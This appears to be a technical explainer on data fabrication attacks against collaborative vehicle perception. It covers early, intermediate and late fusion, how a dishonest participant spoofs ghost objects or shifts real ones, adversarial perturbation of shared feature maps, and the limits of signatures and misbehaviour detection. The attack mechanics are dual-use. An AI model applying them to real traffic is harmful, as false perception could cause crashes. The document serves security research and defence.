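# Data fabrication attacks on collaborative perception: how one vehicle can add or hide objects in another's view

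## How vehicles pool what they see, and what a dishonest one can change

Collaborative perception, also called cooperative or collective perception, is object detection on data pooled from several vehicles or roadside units. It lets a vehicle detect objects that solid obstacles hide from its own sensors. Suppose a car is waiting to turn left across a road, and a truck in the opposite lane hides an approaching car. If a second vehicle further along the road has a clear view of the approaching car and transmits its sensor data, the waiting car can delay a turn that would otherwise have looked safe. In *OPV2V*, Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2021) show a similar simulated scene, in which vehicles at the roadside hide oncoming traffic from a car turning left at a T-junction. They argue that such cases are hard for any detection algorithm on a single vehicle, because the vehicle's sensors return too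 few measurements of the hidden car, or none.

The waiting car now depends on evidence that it cannot check. If the second vehicle is dishonest, it may report a car that does not exist, and the waiting car brakes for nothing. Here, the attacker is the participant that sends false data, the victim is the vehicle whose perception it aims to change, and any other honest participant is a benign vehicle. Spoofing makes the victim detect an object that is not there, called a ghost. Removal makes the victim miss an object that is there. Leaving the approaching car out of the message is not enough for removal, because the waiting car is then no worse off than with no message at all. The attacker has to make the victim overlook something that the victim's own sensors, or those of a benign vehicle, have measured.

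### From laser returns to boxes

Most of this research assumes the vehicles use LiDAR, a sensor that fires laser pulses all around the vehicle and times their reflections. Each reflection gives one 3D point, and the points from one time step, or frame, form a point cloud.

A detector first sorts the points into cells. Of the four detectors that Xu and colleagues test, VoxelNet divides the surrounding space into small boxes, or voxels, and PointPillar divides it into vertical columns, or pillars. A small neural network reduces the points in each cell to a short list of numbers, and further layers combine each cell with its neighbours. The result is a feature map, a grid of numbers in which each cell describes one patch of ground. The numbers are learned in training and have no agreed meaning outside the network that produced them, but their position in the grid shows which place they describe.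 The patch of road thirty metres ahead, for example, always corresponds to the same few cells, so an attacker who wants to change one place knows which cells to change.

The last layers turn the feature map into proposed boxes, each with a position, a size, a heading and a confidence score, which is the detector's estimate of how likely it is that an object is there. Neighbouring cells usually propose slightly different boxes for the same car. Non-maximum suppression removes these duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, then repeats this with the next highest-scoring box that remains.

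The usual measure of overlap is IoU (intersection over union), the area or volume two boxes share divided by the total they cover together. If two boxes are each 4 m long and 2 m wide, and one is 1 m further forward, they share 6 m² and together cover 10 m², so their IoU is 0.6. A detection counts as correct if its IoU with the object's true box meets a chosen threshold, so a box of this size that is 1 m too far forward passes at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.7.

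Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall, the share of real objects found, but usually lowers precision, the share of accepted boxes that are right. The standard score for a detector is average precision, which is the area under the curve of precision against recall and ranges from 0 to 1.

None of the waiting car's pulses reflected off the approaching car, so the cells behind the truck contain no points and the later steps have no data for detecting that car.

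### Three places to share

Another vehicle's data can enter this chain at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. In each case the vehicles also exchange their positions and headings, so the receiver can place all the data in one coordinate frame.

In early fusion, the vehicles send raw point clouds. The receiver adds these points to its own and runs the detector on the combined cloud, so the approaching car appears as a cluster of points in cells that would otherwise be empty. In intermediate fusion, each vehicle runs the first part of the network and sends the resulting feature map. The receiver merges the maps cell by cell and runs the remaining layers on the result. To merge the maps, some systems keep the largest value in each cell, while the one Xu and colleagues propose computes attention weights for each location. In late fusion, each vehicle runs the whole detector and sends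 only the finished boxes and their scores, which the receiver pools before removing duplicates.

The three methods differ in how much bandwidth they need. The simulated LiDAR in OPV2V records 1.3 million points a second. At four 32-bit numbers a point, that is about 166 megabits a second, roughly six times the 27 megabits a second that Xu and colleagues take as the capacity of a vehicle's broadcast at 300 m. A list of boxes fits in about a kilobyte. In *V2X-Real*, Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) judge sending raw data infeasible in real traffic because it needs so much bandwidth. They also fault late fusion, because a box without its surroundings lacks the context that might have corrected it, and the errors of the separate detectors add up.

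Feature maps are a compromise only once they are compressed. Xu and colleagues put a small encoder network on the sending side and a decoder on the receiving side. At a compression of 4,096 times, average precision fell by about 3% but stayed above that of early and late fusion, and the message took about 5 milliseconds to send. These figures imply a compressed message of about 17 kilobytes and an uncompressed map of nearly 70 megabytes, far larger than the points it came from. Later work has kept trying to reduce message size. *WaveComm* (2026) reports size as the base-2 logarithm of the number of bytes, so a drop of one unit means half the data.

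Xu and colleagues compared the options with four detectors. These are their average precisions at an IoU of 0.7 in the simulator's standard towns:

| Detector | No sharing | Late fusion | Early fusion | Intermediate fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | 0.406 | 0.578 | 0.678 | 0.687 |
| PointPillar | 0.602 | 0.781 | 0.800 | 0.815 |
| SECOND | 0.604 | 0.775 | 0.813 | 0.826 |
| VoxelNet | 0.526 | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.864 |

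Sharing of any kind helps a great deal. The evidence that intermediate fusion beats early fusion is weaker, because the intermediate system is Xu and colleagues' own design and uses learned attention, whereas their early fusion simply merges the points. They credit the attention for the difference.

The choice of fusion also determines what an attacker can edit and what a defender can inspect. A false box is easy to write. A false point cloud has to look like something a laser scanner could have recorded, and a receiver can check it for impossible readings, such as points the laser could only have reached by passing through a truck. Feature maps make the best use of the radio channel but are the hardest to audit, because their numbers follow no comparable physical rule that a receiver could check by inspection.

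### The attacker's problem

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, write the problem in a form that covers all three cases. For one frame, let V be the victim's LiDAR data, A the attacker's, and X₁ to X_N those of the benign vehicles. Let f stand for whatever a vehicle does to its data before sharing, and g for whatever the victim does afterwards. With honest participants the victim computes

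y = g( f(V), f(A), f(X₁), …, f(X_N) ),

where y is the final list of boxes. In early fusion f does next to nothing and g is the entire detector. In late fusion f is the entire detector and g does little more than remove duplicates. In intermediate fusion the cut runs through the network.

The attacker sends f(A) + δ in place of f(A). The change δ is the perturbation, and the victim now computes

y′ = g( f(V), f(A) + δ, f(X₁), …, f(X_N) ).

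The attacker looks for the δ that solves

maximise I(y′) subject to C(δ).

The plus sign means ordinary addition for feature maps, which are grids of numbers. For point clouds and box lists, it stands for the attacker adding, moving or deleting points or boxes.

The fitness function I measures how close the victim's perception is to what the attacker wants. For spoofing, I might be the confidence score of a box at a chosen spot, and for removal, the negative of that score. Both are targeted attacks, which change the perception of one chosen place or object. In an untargeted attack, I rewards errors anywhere. Zhang and colleagues require attacks to be targeted because only an attacker who can choose the place can create a particular hazard, such as a ghost car in the victim's lane, and because errors all over the scene reveal the attack.

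The constraints C limit the perturbation to changes that will pass as normal data. A forged point cloud must have laser angles that match the sensor, a believable point density, and shadows behind solid objects. Forged features must have values within the network's normal output range.

The attacker also has limited time. A LiDAR typically completes a cycle in about 100 milliseconds, and the vehicles' cycles are not synchronized. The attacker has to finish δ before the victim merges the data for that frame, and the victim's own scan V may not exist yet. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier work for assuming that the attacker already had every vehicle's data for the frame under attack. Their attacker works from the previous frame and carries the result forward to the current one.

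For intermediate fusion the usual way to find δ is PGD (projected gradient descent), which repeats one small step many times:

δₖ₊₁ = Π( δₖ + α ∇I(δₖ) ).

Here ∇I is the gradient, which gives how fast I rises as each number in δ rises. The step size α sets how far to move. The projection Π then replaces the result with the nearest perturbation that C allows. Where C is a range for each number, projection moves any value outside its range back to the nearest limit. The plus sign strictly makes this an ascent, but if the goal were to minimise a loss instead of maximising a fitness, the sign would flip and the procedure would be a descent, as its name says. A common variant keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so that every number moves by the same amount. The procedure moves towards a good δ but isn't guaranteed to find the best one. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass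 through g, which makes the 100-millisecond cycle a severe constraint.

To compute the gradient, the attacker needs white-box access, meaning it must know the perception model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues consider this realistic because a vehicle that takes part in feature sharing has the model on board. Their argument is strongest when all vehicles in a fleet run the same network, and weaker if manufacturers use different networks or can keep owners from accessing the parameters. Gradients are also harder to use against early fusion, because sorting points into cells is a discontinuous step that they don't pass through cleanly. Attackers have therefore used other methods against shared point clouds.

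Average precision is a poor measure of how well an attack or defence works. One ghost car barely changes a score computed over thousands of boxes, yet it may make the victim brake. Papers on targeted attacks therefore report a success rate, the share of attempts in which the chosen object appeared or disappeared. Papers on defences usually report the true positive rate, which is the share of real anomalies flagged, and the false positive rate, which is the share of normal cases wrongly flagged. A defence that checks ten frames a second with a false positive rate of 1% per frame raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average, and a car that brakes at each one is a hazard even without an attacker.

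### What a signature proves

In the usual threat model, the attacker controls one legitimate participant. Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker has physical control of at least one vehicle in the group, including its software and hardware. The attacker can alter sensor data, interfere with the vehicle's computation and transmit any data, but cannot break the cryptography. Zhang and colleagues also assume the attacker does not control every vehicle around the victim, because they consider that impractical and too expensive on a busy road. They exclude attacks that shine lasers into a sensor or fake its GPS signal, because those threaten any automated vehicle, connected or not.

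Cryptography does little against such an attacker. Vehicle communication in Europe and North America relies on layers of certificates, described in *ITS cybersecurity controls* from ISO/TC 204, the standards committee for intelligent transport systems. Each device holds the certificate of a root authority as its trust anchor. Intermediate authorities below the root issue each device a long-term enrolment credential that proves it is genuine. The device uses this credential to obtain short-lived certificates for signing its everyday messages. A receiver accepts a message only if the signature is valid and the certificate traces back to a root it trusts. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) calls for a digital signature on every message in cooperative intelligent transport systems (C-ITS), the European name for these services, to secure the message's integrity and the sender's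 authenticity.

A signature shows only that a message came from the holder of a valid key and that nobody altered it on the way. The signing software cannot check whether the car described in the message is really on the road. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the attacker modifies the data before wrapping it in the protocol message, and the protection begins only at the wrapping. The false message therefore carries a valid signature from a valid key.

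Protection could start earlier, by running the perception software inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed region of the processor that even the vehicle's owner cannot tamper with. Zhang and colleagues think this might help in principle, but consider it difficult to deploy and vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from indirect signals such as timing or power use.

The certificates are also designed to protect drivers' privacy, which makes liars harder to detect. *Privacy by Design Aspects of C-V2X* (2020), a white paper from 5GAA, an industry association of carmakers and telecommunications firms, describes pseudonym certificates that contain no identifying information, so that nobody can follow a driver through the day by collecting broadcasts. This also makes it harder for a receiver to tell that two false messages, sent hours apart, came from the same vehicle.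 Any defence that builds a record of which vehicles have lied has to work around this.

An attacker may not need to take over a properly enrolled car if the process for issuing credentials is weak. Security researcher Q Misell addressed this in *All Cars Are Broadcasting*, a talk on European vehicle certificates. According to Laskov's post *Security analysis & insights into C-ITS standard*, Misell found the architecture sound but its implementation flawed, with the organisations that establish trust as the weakest link. The post lists headline points without supporting cases, so it supports little more than caution about the phrase "valid credentials". If Misell is right, though, the assumption of a single attacker may be too optimistic, because someone who can obtain credentials improperly has no obvious reason to stop at one set.

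### The recordings that researchers test on

Researchers test these attacks by replaying recorded scenes and altering one vehicle's contribution, because they can't try them on drivers in traffic. Much of the work uses OPV2V, a dataset that Xu and colleagues built in the driving simulator CARLA. It has 73 scenes, with 11,464 frames and 232,913 labelled vehicles. The scenes are set in eight towns that come with the simulator and a ninth that imitates Culver City in Los Angeles. Each frame has between two and seven connected vehicles, with an average of slightly under three.

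Two details of OPV2V matter for attacks. First, the list of objects a detector should find includes every vehicle hit by the LiDAR of at least one connected vehicle, even if the receiving car could not see it. The gains in the table above therefore come partly from objects that the receiver knows about only through other vehicles' data. Second, a typical frame has fewer than three connected vehicles, so a car hidden from the receiver can easily be visible to only one other. Xu and colleagues also varied the number of connected vehicles at a crowded junction. Precision rose with each added vehicle, but more slowly from the fourth on, which they attribute to four viewpoints already covering most of the blind spots. A defence that checks one vehicle's data against another's has the most data to compare in traffic this dense when several of the cars are connected.

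Results from a simulator may not hold on real streets, and the V2X-Real dataset is one attempt to address this. Xiang and colleagues drove two automated cars past two roadside units, all with LiDAR and cameras, for over 75 hours across three months. They selected 68 scenarios with 33,000 LiDAR frames and more than 1.2 million labelled boxes in ten categories, including pedestrians and cyclists. The traffic is dense, with an average of 36 objects in a scene, but most of the data comes from one intersection and the streets around it, so good results on it are limited evidence that a method works in general.

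In real recordings, benign vehicles also disagree about where objects are. Xiang and colleagues had to label the two cars' data separately because each car's estimate of its own position was off by a different amount from scene to scene. Even small pose errors matter at a distance. The simulated positioning unit in OPV2V has a specified heading error of 2°, which shifts the reported position of a car 50 m away about 1.7 m to the side. For a car 2 m wide, the IoU between the reported box and the true one then drops below 0.1. A defence has to distinguish a benign vehicle with a small heading error from an attacker who reports a ghost next to a real car, and the two can look much alike.

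*SimBEV2X* (2026) describes its newer dataset, also made with the CARLA simulator, as the largest of its kind, with 258 scenes containing up to eight connected vehicles and four roadside units. OPV2V is still a standard benchmark, and *WaveComm* reports its results on it.

### What is on the road in 2026

Three kinds of sharing have similar names but are at very different stages. Basic status messages are already in production cars. They contain a vehicle's position, speed and a few other facts about itself, but nothing about what its sensors see. Laskov calculates that a car may send up to 864,000 of them a day, or ten a second around the clock. Microsec, which sells the certificate systems, reports in its blog post *V2X PKI hits road* that more than 500,000 European passenger cars can receive such messages. The figure dates from before 2025 and comes from an interested party, so it gives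 the order of magnitude at best. The institutions behind the certificates are still developing; the European Commission publishes the list of trusted root authorities on a website it describes as a pilot.

Status messages can also be falsified, and Rochester Institute of Technology's *Introduction to Connected Vehicle Security* (2026) warns that one forged message could provoke an unnecessary and risky manoeuvre. But a false status message can only misreport its sender. An attacker who wants to add a nonexistent pedestrian at a junction or hide a third party's car needs a system in which vehicles report on objects other than themselves.

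Sharing of detected objects or sensor data has reached road demonstrations. The industry association 5GAA describes one by the supplier Valeo and the software firm Marben, in which two vehicles shared sensor data and triggered a warning about a pedestrian at a junction with an obstructed view. 5GAA's roadmap forecasts that mass deployment of the underlying radio technology, 5G-V2X, in commercial models will begin between 2026 and 2029. That forecast is for the radio link, which a carmaker could install and use only for status messages.

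Vehicles still share feature maps mostly in research, partly because of limited bandwidth and partly because a feature map is usable only by a network trained to read it. Two manufacturers would have to agree on a common network, or on a translation between theirs, before their cars could exchange feature maps. Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, reviewed about 400 publications up to May 2026 and found that researchers still evaluate cooperative driving largely in simulation, on curated benchmarks and in offline tests.

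The evidence for data fabrication also comes from experiments. Zhang and colleagues went further than most by using three real cars, but they tested them at MCity, a closed mock town for vehicle tests. Such experiments show that an attack can work under stated conditions, but they can't show whether anyone has tried one in public traffic. There is little in traffic to attack through feature maps yet. With status messages and shared objects, a false report with a valid signature would leave a detection that turned out wrong in the victim's log, as an ordinary sensor fault would.

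## False entries in shared object lists

An attacker in a late-fusion system can add an invented box to its list of detections, or leave a real one out, and sign the message as usual. This requires neither gradients nor a copy of the detector. Zhang and colleagues thought the attack too easy to need a method, but they measured its results and found that adding a box nearly always works, while leaving one out almost never hides the object.

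### What the messages carry

Two standards cover the exchange of detected objects. *Collective Perception Service* (2023), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), defines the Collective Perception Message (CPM). SAE International's *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (2022), known as J3224, defines a similar service for vehicles and roadside units. V2X (vehicle-to-everything) is the general name for these radio links.

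A CPM gives the sender's position and a reference time. It can also describe the sender's sensors, including the region each one covers, and list the objects they have detected. Every object entry must include an identifier, a measurement time and a position. Speed, acceleration, heading, size, class and age (the time since the sender first detected the object) are optional. The sender must also give its own estimate of the error in each position or motion value, at a 95% confidence level.

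The sender may also grade the quality of its evidence for an object. ETSI computes this grade as a weighted average of three ratings, each from 0 to 15, rounded down:

Q = ⌊ (w_d r_d + w_c r_c + w_a r_a) / (w_d + w_c + w_a) ⌋.

The age rating r_a rises by one point for every 100 milliseconds of the object's age. r_c comes from a running average of the detector's confidence, and r_d from a running average of whether the detector found the object at each step. The sender computes all of these values itself, so an attacker who claims perfect detection of an invented car can get the top grade of 15 for it as soon as its stated age reaches 1.5 seconds. The grade helps a receiver weigh honest reports from good and poor sensors, but it does not protect against fabricated reports.

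In *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service*, Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues (2021) assessed an earlier ETSI report on the same service. They assumed that an insider can set every field to any value and identified 16 attacks. In one, the attacker copies an object from another vehicle's message and changes only its location, so the ghost object has a believable size and speed. In another, the attacker declares an occupied area free.

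Ansari and colleagues rated two of the attacks as high risk, six as medium and eight as low. Each overall rating follows the majority of three criteria (how easy the attack is to reproduce, how much harm it does and how hard it is to detect), so an attack can be severe on one criterion and still be rated low. The team also considered the attacks easy to detect, but only if receivers apply the suggested defences, most of which need a second honest report of the same place.

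### Why a ghost survives and a deleted car returns

The simplest receiver keeps the union of all reports, or every box from every list except duplicates. In an invented example, the victim, a benign vehicle and the attacker can all see the same car. Its true centre is 20.2 m along the road, and every box is 4 m long and 2 m wide. The receiver uses an IoU threshold of 0.5 to identify duplicates. The victim always reports the car at 20.0 m with a score of 0.55, and the benign vehicle reports it at 20.4 m with a score of 0.80.

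| Attacker's choice | Boxes the attacker sends (score) | Final list (score) |
|---|---|---|
| Be honest | 20.2 m (0.90) | 20.2 m (0.90) |
| Add a ghost | 20.2 m (0.90), 40.0 m (0.99) | 40.0 m (0.99), 20.2 m (0.90) |
| Leave the car out | none | 20.4 m (0.80) |
| Shift the car by 1 m | 21.2 m (0.99) | 21.2 m (0.99) |
| Shift the car by 2 m | 22.2 m (0.99) | 22.2 m (0.99), 20.4 m (0.80) |

The ghost at 40 m survives because no other box overlaps it. Duplicate removal compares only reported boxes, so the lack of a detection there from the other two vehicles has no effect. When the attacker leaves the real car out of its list, the benign vehicle's box replaces the missing one. The car's score drops from 0.90 to 0.80 and its position moves by 20 cm. To hide the car, the attacker would have to delete entries from lists it does not control.

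Zhang and colleagues ran each attack on 300 simulated scenes. Spoofing succeeded in 98.7% of them and removal in 0.3%, or one scene. The ghost had an IoU of 0.96 with the place the attacker had chosen and a score of 0.99. After an attempted removal, the best remaining box still had an IoU of 0.78 with the real car and a score of 0.53. The scenes had three to five connected vehicles, so at least one benign vehicle besides the victim was always present to supply the missing box. On an emptier road, removal would probably fail less often. The late-fusion figures come only from simulation, since the case studies with real cars used the other two kinds of fusion.

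The last two rows of the table show an exception to the rule that real cars survive. A false box that overlaps the honest ones and has a higher score deletes them as duplicates, and in late fusion the attacker writes the score itself. For two aligned boxes of length L, one shifted forward by s, the IoU is (L − s)/(L + s). With a duplicate threshold t, the false box therefore displaces an honest one only if

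s < L(1 − t)/(1 + t).

For a 4 m car and a threshold of 0.5, the limit is 1.33 m along the road and, using the car's width in the same formula, 0.67 m sideways. At a threshold of 0.3, the limits grow to 2.15 m and 1.08 m, so a receiver that removes duplicates more aggressively lets the attacker shift the box farther. Beyond the limit, the receiver keeps both boxes, and the attacker has only added a ghost that partly overlaps a real car.

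Zhang and colleagues would not count the 1 m shift as a removal. Their test requires that no remaining box overlap the real car, but a shifted box must overlap an honest box to delete it. At an accuracy threshold of 0.7, though, the shifted box counts as both a miss and a false alarm. The 0.3% therefore measures how rarely a car disappears and gives little information about how accurately the victim still places it. A metre hardly matters when the victim is deciding whether to brake for a car far ahead, but half a metre sideways could matter when it is about to squeeze past one. An attacker might also increase the shift over many frames.

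A receiver could instead accept an object only if at least two vehicles report it. It would then reject the ghost at 40 m, which only the attacker reports. But it would also reject a real car hidden behind a truck if only one other vehicle could see it, and revealing such cars is the main purpose of sharing. The rule would make it easier to hide objects too, because if only the attacker and one benign vehicle could see a car, the attacker could hide it from the receiver by leaving it off its list.

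Using reports of empty road as evidence creates a similar problem. If a receiver lets a confident report of empty road cancel a reported car, this helps it reject ghost cars, but an attacker could also hide a real car by falsely reporting that the road is empty. Ansari and colleagues note that the receiver can check such a report only once it has a direct view of the place.

### A roadside unit that directs merging traffic

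In *Security attacks impact for collective perception based roadside assistance*, Hadded, Merdrignac and colleagues (2020) simulated a motorway on-ramp where a roadside unit coordinates merging vehicles. They added a perception model to an existing control algorithm so that the unit could better detect nearby objects. They then built several attack models and measured how these affected the merging algorithm.

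In such a system, one false entry can affect every car that the unit directs. A ghost on the main carriageway could make the unit hold back a merging car or open an unnecessary gap. An omission could be worse. If the attacker is the only source of data on a car that does not transmit, leaving it out could lead the unit to assign its space to another car.

Zhang and colleagues list this attack as able to add and remove objects without local computation. This is consistent with their 0.3% figure because the effect of a deletion depends on how many participants reported the object. A deleted car reappears only if an honest participant has also reported it.

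### What a receiver can compare

A receiver can first check whether a message is internally consistent. Ansari and colleagues suggest testing whether each reported object lies within the area the sender's sensors cover, which catches ghosts placed at random. But the attacker also writes the description of those sensors. In their example, a vehicle whose sensors reach 100 m claims a range of 200 m and reports objects at 190 m. They propose recording each vehicle's sensing capabilities in its certificate. This would expose the inflated range, but not a ghost placed at 50 m, within the vehicle's real range.

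A receiver can check shared data against its own sensors, which are harder to fool with a false message. *MISO-V* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents a misbehaviour detector for collective perception that does this, according to Zhang and colleagues. A 2019 misbehaviour detection system by Ambrosin and colleagues included a similar check. In Zhang and colleagues' account of that system, each vehicle compares the final detections with its own occupancy map, a plan of the road that marks each area as free, occupied or unknown. A box in an area marked free is suspicious. If the area is unknown, the vehicle has nothing to compare the box with, so the check fails in the hidden places where the victim most needs outside help.

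Even so, local maps help detect many false entries at close range. Against late-fusion spoofing, Zhang and colleagues' detector reached a true positive rate of 78.1% with the victim's map alone and 84.8% when benign vehicles shared theirs. Both rates count ordinary detector errors as well as attacks. The targets were all within 30 m of the victim, where its own view is usually good, so the local map would probably help less with a ghost further away.

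Comparing messages from different vehicles extends the check to places the victim can't see. If vehicles A and B both cover an area and only A reports an object there, A may have invented it or B may have suppressed it. Ansari and colleagues would raise the suspicion level of both. Jiahao Zhang (2023), in a doctoral poster at Sorbonne University, calls such a disagreement a "word against word" conflict. B may also be honest but have missed the object because someone blinded its sensors from outside.

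B may also have innocently omitted an object because of the message standard it follows. According to *Resilience of Task-Oriented V2X Networks to Incomplete Information Sharing* (2026), vehicles following the SAE standard send every object they detect, while those following ETSI's send a subset chosen by how the objects move. An ETSI message may therefore leave out a slow or stationary object that the sender has detected. For this reason, ETSI tells receivers to keep tracking objects from earlier messages. The detector in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) accumulates repeated omissions and unmatched boxes before it assesses a sender's trustworthiness, rather than reacting to a single omission.

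In the system by Ambrosin and colleagues, several vehicles run their own checks and combine the results by majority vote. Zhang and colleagues point out that the attacker can send the false data only to the victim. The other vehicles then never receive the ghost object, find nothing wrong and outvote the victim. This is a serious weakness wherever vehicles exchange data over individual links. It should be harder to exploit when vehicles broadcast their object lists, because any vehicle in range can receive the same message.

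If a reported object is itself a connected car, the receiver can also compare the entry with that car's status messages. *Misbehavior Detection Using Collective Perception under Privacy Considerations* (2021) does the reverse, using other vehicles' observations to check whether a status message is true. Ansari and colleagues caution that the two messages arrive at different times, so the receiver has to predict the car's motion before comparing them. An insider can also falsify both kinds of message, so neither is a trusted reference.

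### Fewer reports and false alarms

Most of these checks need several vehicles to report the same object, but channel designers are trying to avoid such duplication. ETSI's earlier report included rules for dropping redundant objects when the radio channel is busy, and Ansari and colleagues warned that these rules would remove the evidence their defences need. *Frugal Collective Perception* (2026) also proposes that a vehicle not report an object if another vehicle has reported it recently enough for safe decisions.

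Such a rule could also strengthen the shifted-box attack. If benign vehicles accept the attacker's displaced box as a fresh report of the same car, they may withhold the accurate boxes that would contradict it. However, the proposal requires vehicles to always report highly critical objects, which would limit the damage if that requirement overrides the rule about withholding reports.

A car sometimes has only one report of an object and nothing to compare it with. *Perception Sharing for Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Using Sensor Data Sharing Messages*, from the US Federal Highway Administration, illustrates a simulated crossing where parked delivery vehicles hide a pedestrian from a car about to turn left. A roadside unit detects the pedestrian and broadcasts a J3224 message, which lets the car detect the pedestrian too. If the pedestrian in the message were invented, a car in that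 position could not find out by comparing reports.

Unintentional errors can cause false alarms in any of these comparisons. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data Can Improve* examines measurement errors, lost packets and inaccurate satellite positioning, and identifies ghost vehicles created during fusion as a key challenge even without an attacker.

An attacker may even want the victim to detect a conflict. Ansari and colleagues describe a victim that gives equal weight to its own sensors and received messages, and enters a fail-safe mode when they disagree. The attacker reports a stationary ghost ahead and sends a matching false emergency-braking warning. The victim correctly detects that its sensors contradict the messages, but the fail-safe mode disrupts its driving. A receiver needs a way to discard a doubtful report without treating every conflict as an emergency.

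### Reporting a liar in 2026

A vehicle that detects a false CPM can ignore it, but other vehicles remain exposed unless an authority can act on the sender's certificate. Standards for this have lagged behind those for the CPM. ETSI's *Pre-standardization study on Misbehavior Detection* (2020) included an annex on CPMs with an attack model and a list of open issues. A year later, Ansari and colleagues found that the draft reporting standard left CPM detectors to a future version.

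The gap was still there in January 2026. ETSI's *Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2026) specifies how a vehicle reports suspected misbehaviour to a central authority. It has specific report structures for status messages and hazard warnings, and generic ones for any application, but none specific to CPMs. Its examples of individual detectors also cover only those two message types. The 2018 European certificate policy that the standard cites leaves the requirements for the reporting system to a later release.

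## The first attack on shared neural-network features

A feature map, unlike an object list, has no entries that the receiving vehicle can read and compare with other reports when in doubt. *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) showed that one participant can ruin another's detections by very slightly changing the numbers in the feature map it sends. Zhang and colleagues call this the first attack specific to intermediate fusion, and papers from 2026 still use it as a baseline. Its main target was V2VNet, a feature-sharing detector that several of the same researchers had helped design.

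### Why an unreadable map is open to attack

Researchers first discovered adversarial attacks in image classifiers. Changing each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice can make a network assign a picture to the wrong class. PGD needs only a grid of numbers and the gradient of the output with respect to each of them, so it also works on inputs that aren't pictures. In intermediate fusion, the part of the network that the victim runs after sharing, g, also takes grids of numbers as its input. The attacker can therefore treat its own outgoing feature map as the image and alter it directly, without finding a street scene that would produce the altered map. The step that sorts laser points into cells blocks gradients, but it comes before sharing, so the attack doesn't need gradients through it.

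A small change to the features does harm only if it has the right direction. Consider a layer that adds up 10,000 feature values with equal weights. If the attacker raises every value by ε, the sum rises by 10,000ε. If the attacker instead changes each value by a random amount between −ε and ε, most of the changes cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 58ε. Tu and colleagues compared their attack with random noise within the same limit, and the noise had no effect on their detectors' results.

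That limit is

|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every number i in the map,

with ε = 0.1 in the experiments. In attacks on images, such a bound represents what a human eye would miss. Nobody looks at feature maps in traffic, so here it represents what a software check on the message might miss. It applies only to the message, and places no restriction on how strange the resulting boxes may be.

### Raising false boxes and lowering true ones

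The attacker first computes the boxes that the victim would get from honest messages. It uses these as its reference, because it may not know where the objects really are. The detector gives each proposed box a score for every object class and one for background, meaning no object. For a proposal that it would normally assign to an object, let s′ be the score of that class after the perturbation, b the original box and b′ the new one. For a proposal that it would normally assign to background, let s′ be the score of the most likely object class. The attacker minimises the sum over all proposals of

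ℓ = −log(1 − s′) · IoU(b′, b) for objects,

ℓ = λ s′ log(1 − s′) for background,

where λ sets how much the background proposals count. Proposals about which the detector was unsure from the start count for nothing.

The object formula falls when the object's score drops or its box slides away from the original, so minimising it produces misses and badly placed boxes. The background formula falls when an empty place starts to score as an object. (The paper prints this one with an extra minus sign, which would lower the false scores and contradicts the accompanying text.)

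The logarithms suit non-maximum suppression, which keeps only the highest-scoring box in each place, so the attacker gains most by pushing hardest on high scores. The slope of −log(1 − s) is 1/(1 − s), which is 2 at a score of 0.5 and 10 at 0.9. An attacker who reversed the usual training loss would minimise log s, whose slope of 1/s is also 2 at 0.5 but only 1.1 at 0.9, so the boxes most likely to survive would get the weakest push. With two vehicles, the reversed training loss cut average precision from 0.82 to 0.21, and the purpose-built loss cut it to 0.08. The extra factor s′ in the background formula concentrates the effort on one false box in each neighbourhood, since non-maximum suppression would delete the others.

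### Carrying the perturbation forward

Consecutive LiDAR frames are a tenth of a second apart and differ little. Tu and colleagues therefore keep the last perturbation, shift and rotate it to allow for the attacker's own movement, and add a single gradient step:

δₜ₊₁ = H(δₜ) − α ∇ℓₜ₊₁.

H is the shift and rotation, α is the step size, and ∇ℓₜ₊₁ is the gradient of the total loss at the new frame. The attack then applies the usual PGD projection to the limit ε.

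Most of the attack's strength comes from this reuse. With two vehicles, average precision under attack was 0.08 with reuse and 0.57 without, even though the version without reuse used a method that is more effective in a single step. Correcting for movement made little difference. Leaving it out made the attack slightly stronger with two vehicles and weakened it by about 0.01 with six.

### Two tasks, and the effect of honest company

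The vehicle experiments used the dataset made for V2VNet, in which a simulator takes real LiDAR recordings and recomputes each scene from the positions of other vehicles in it. The evaluation covered 96,862 frames with up to seven participants, always including one attacker.

Tu and colleagues used a tabletop task to represent a group of drones with cameras. They placed four to eight objects from ShapeNet, a library of 3D models, on a virtual table and recorded colour and depth images from two to seven viewpoints. The attacker took 15 gradient steps per scene in this task, compared with one per frame for the vehicles.

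With only the attacker and the victim present, average precision at an IoU of 0.7 fell from 0.82 to 0.08 for vehicles and from 0.66 to below 0.01 on the tabletop. More participants weakened the attack. If the victim averages N maps, a change of ε in one of them moves the average by ε/N, which is half of ε with two participants and a sixth of it with six. Tu and colleagues compared this plain averaging with V2VNet's own fusion, a graph neural network that averages incoming messages at each node, and with two versions of that network that use a median instead:

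| Fusion method | Honest, 2 vehicles | Honest, 4 | Honest, 6 | One attacker, 2 vehicles | One attacker, 4 | One attacker, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.821 | 0.893 | 0.924 | 0.009 | 0.129 | 0.418 |
| Graph network, mean (V2VNet) | 0.822 | 0.899 | 0.929 | 0.076 | 0.523 | 0.762 |
| Graph network, median | 0.821 | 0.871 | 0.908 | 0.128 | 0.677 | 0.863 |
| Graph network, softened median | 0.822 | 0.897 | 0.925 | 0.215 | 0.614 | 0.850 |

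Even with six vehicles, one attacker left V2VNet at 0.76, below the 0.82 it reached with a single honest partner. A median resists better because one extreme value cannot move it past the honest values around it. The median helps little with two vehicles, because there is no honest majority. It can also discard honest evidence as an outlier when only one vehicle can see a hidden car, which may partly explain why the median scored lower than the mean on honest data from four or six vehicles.

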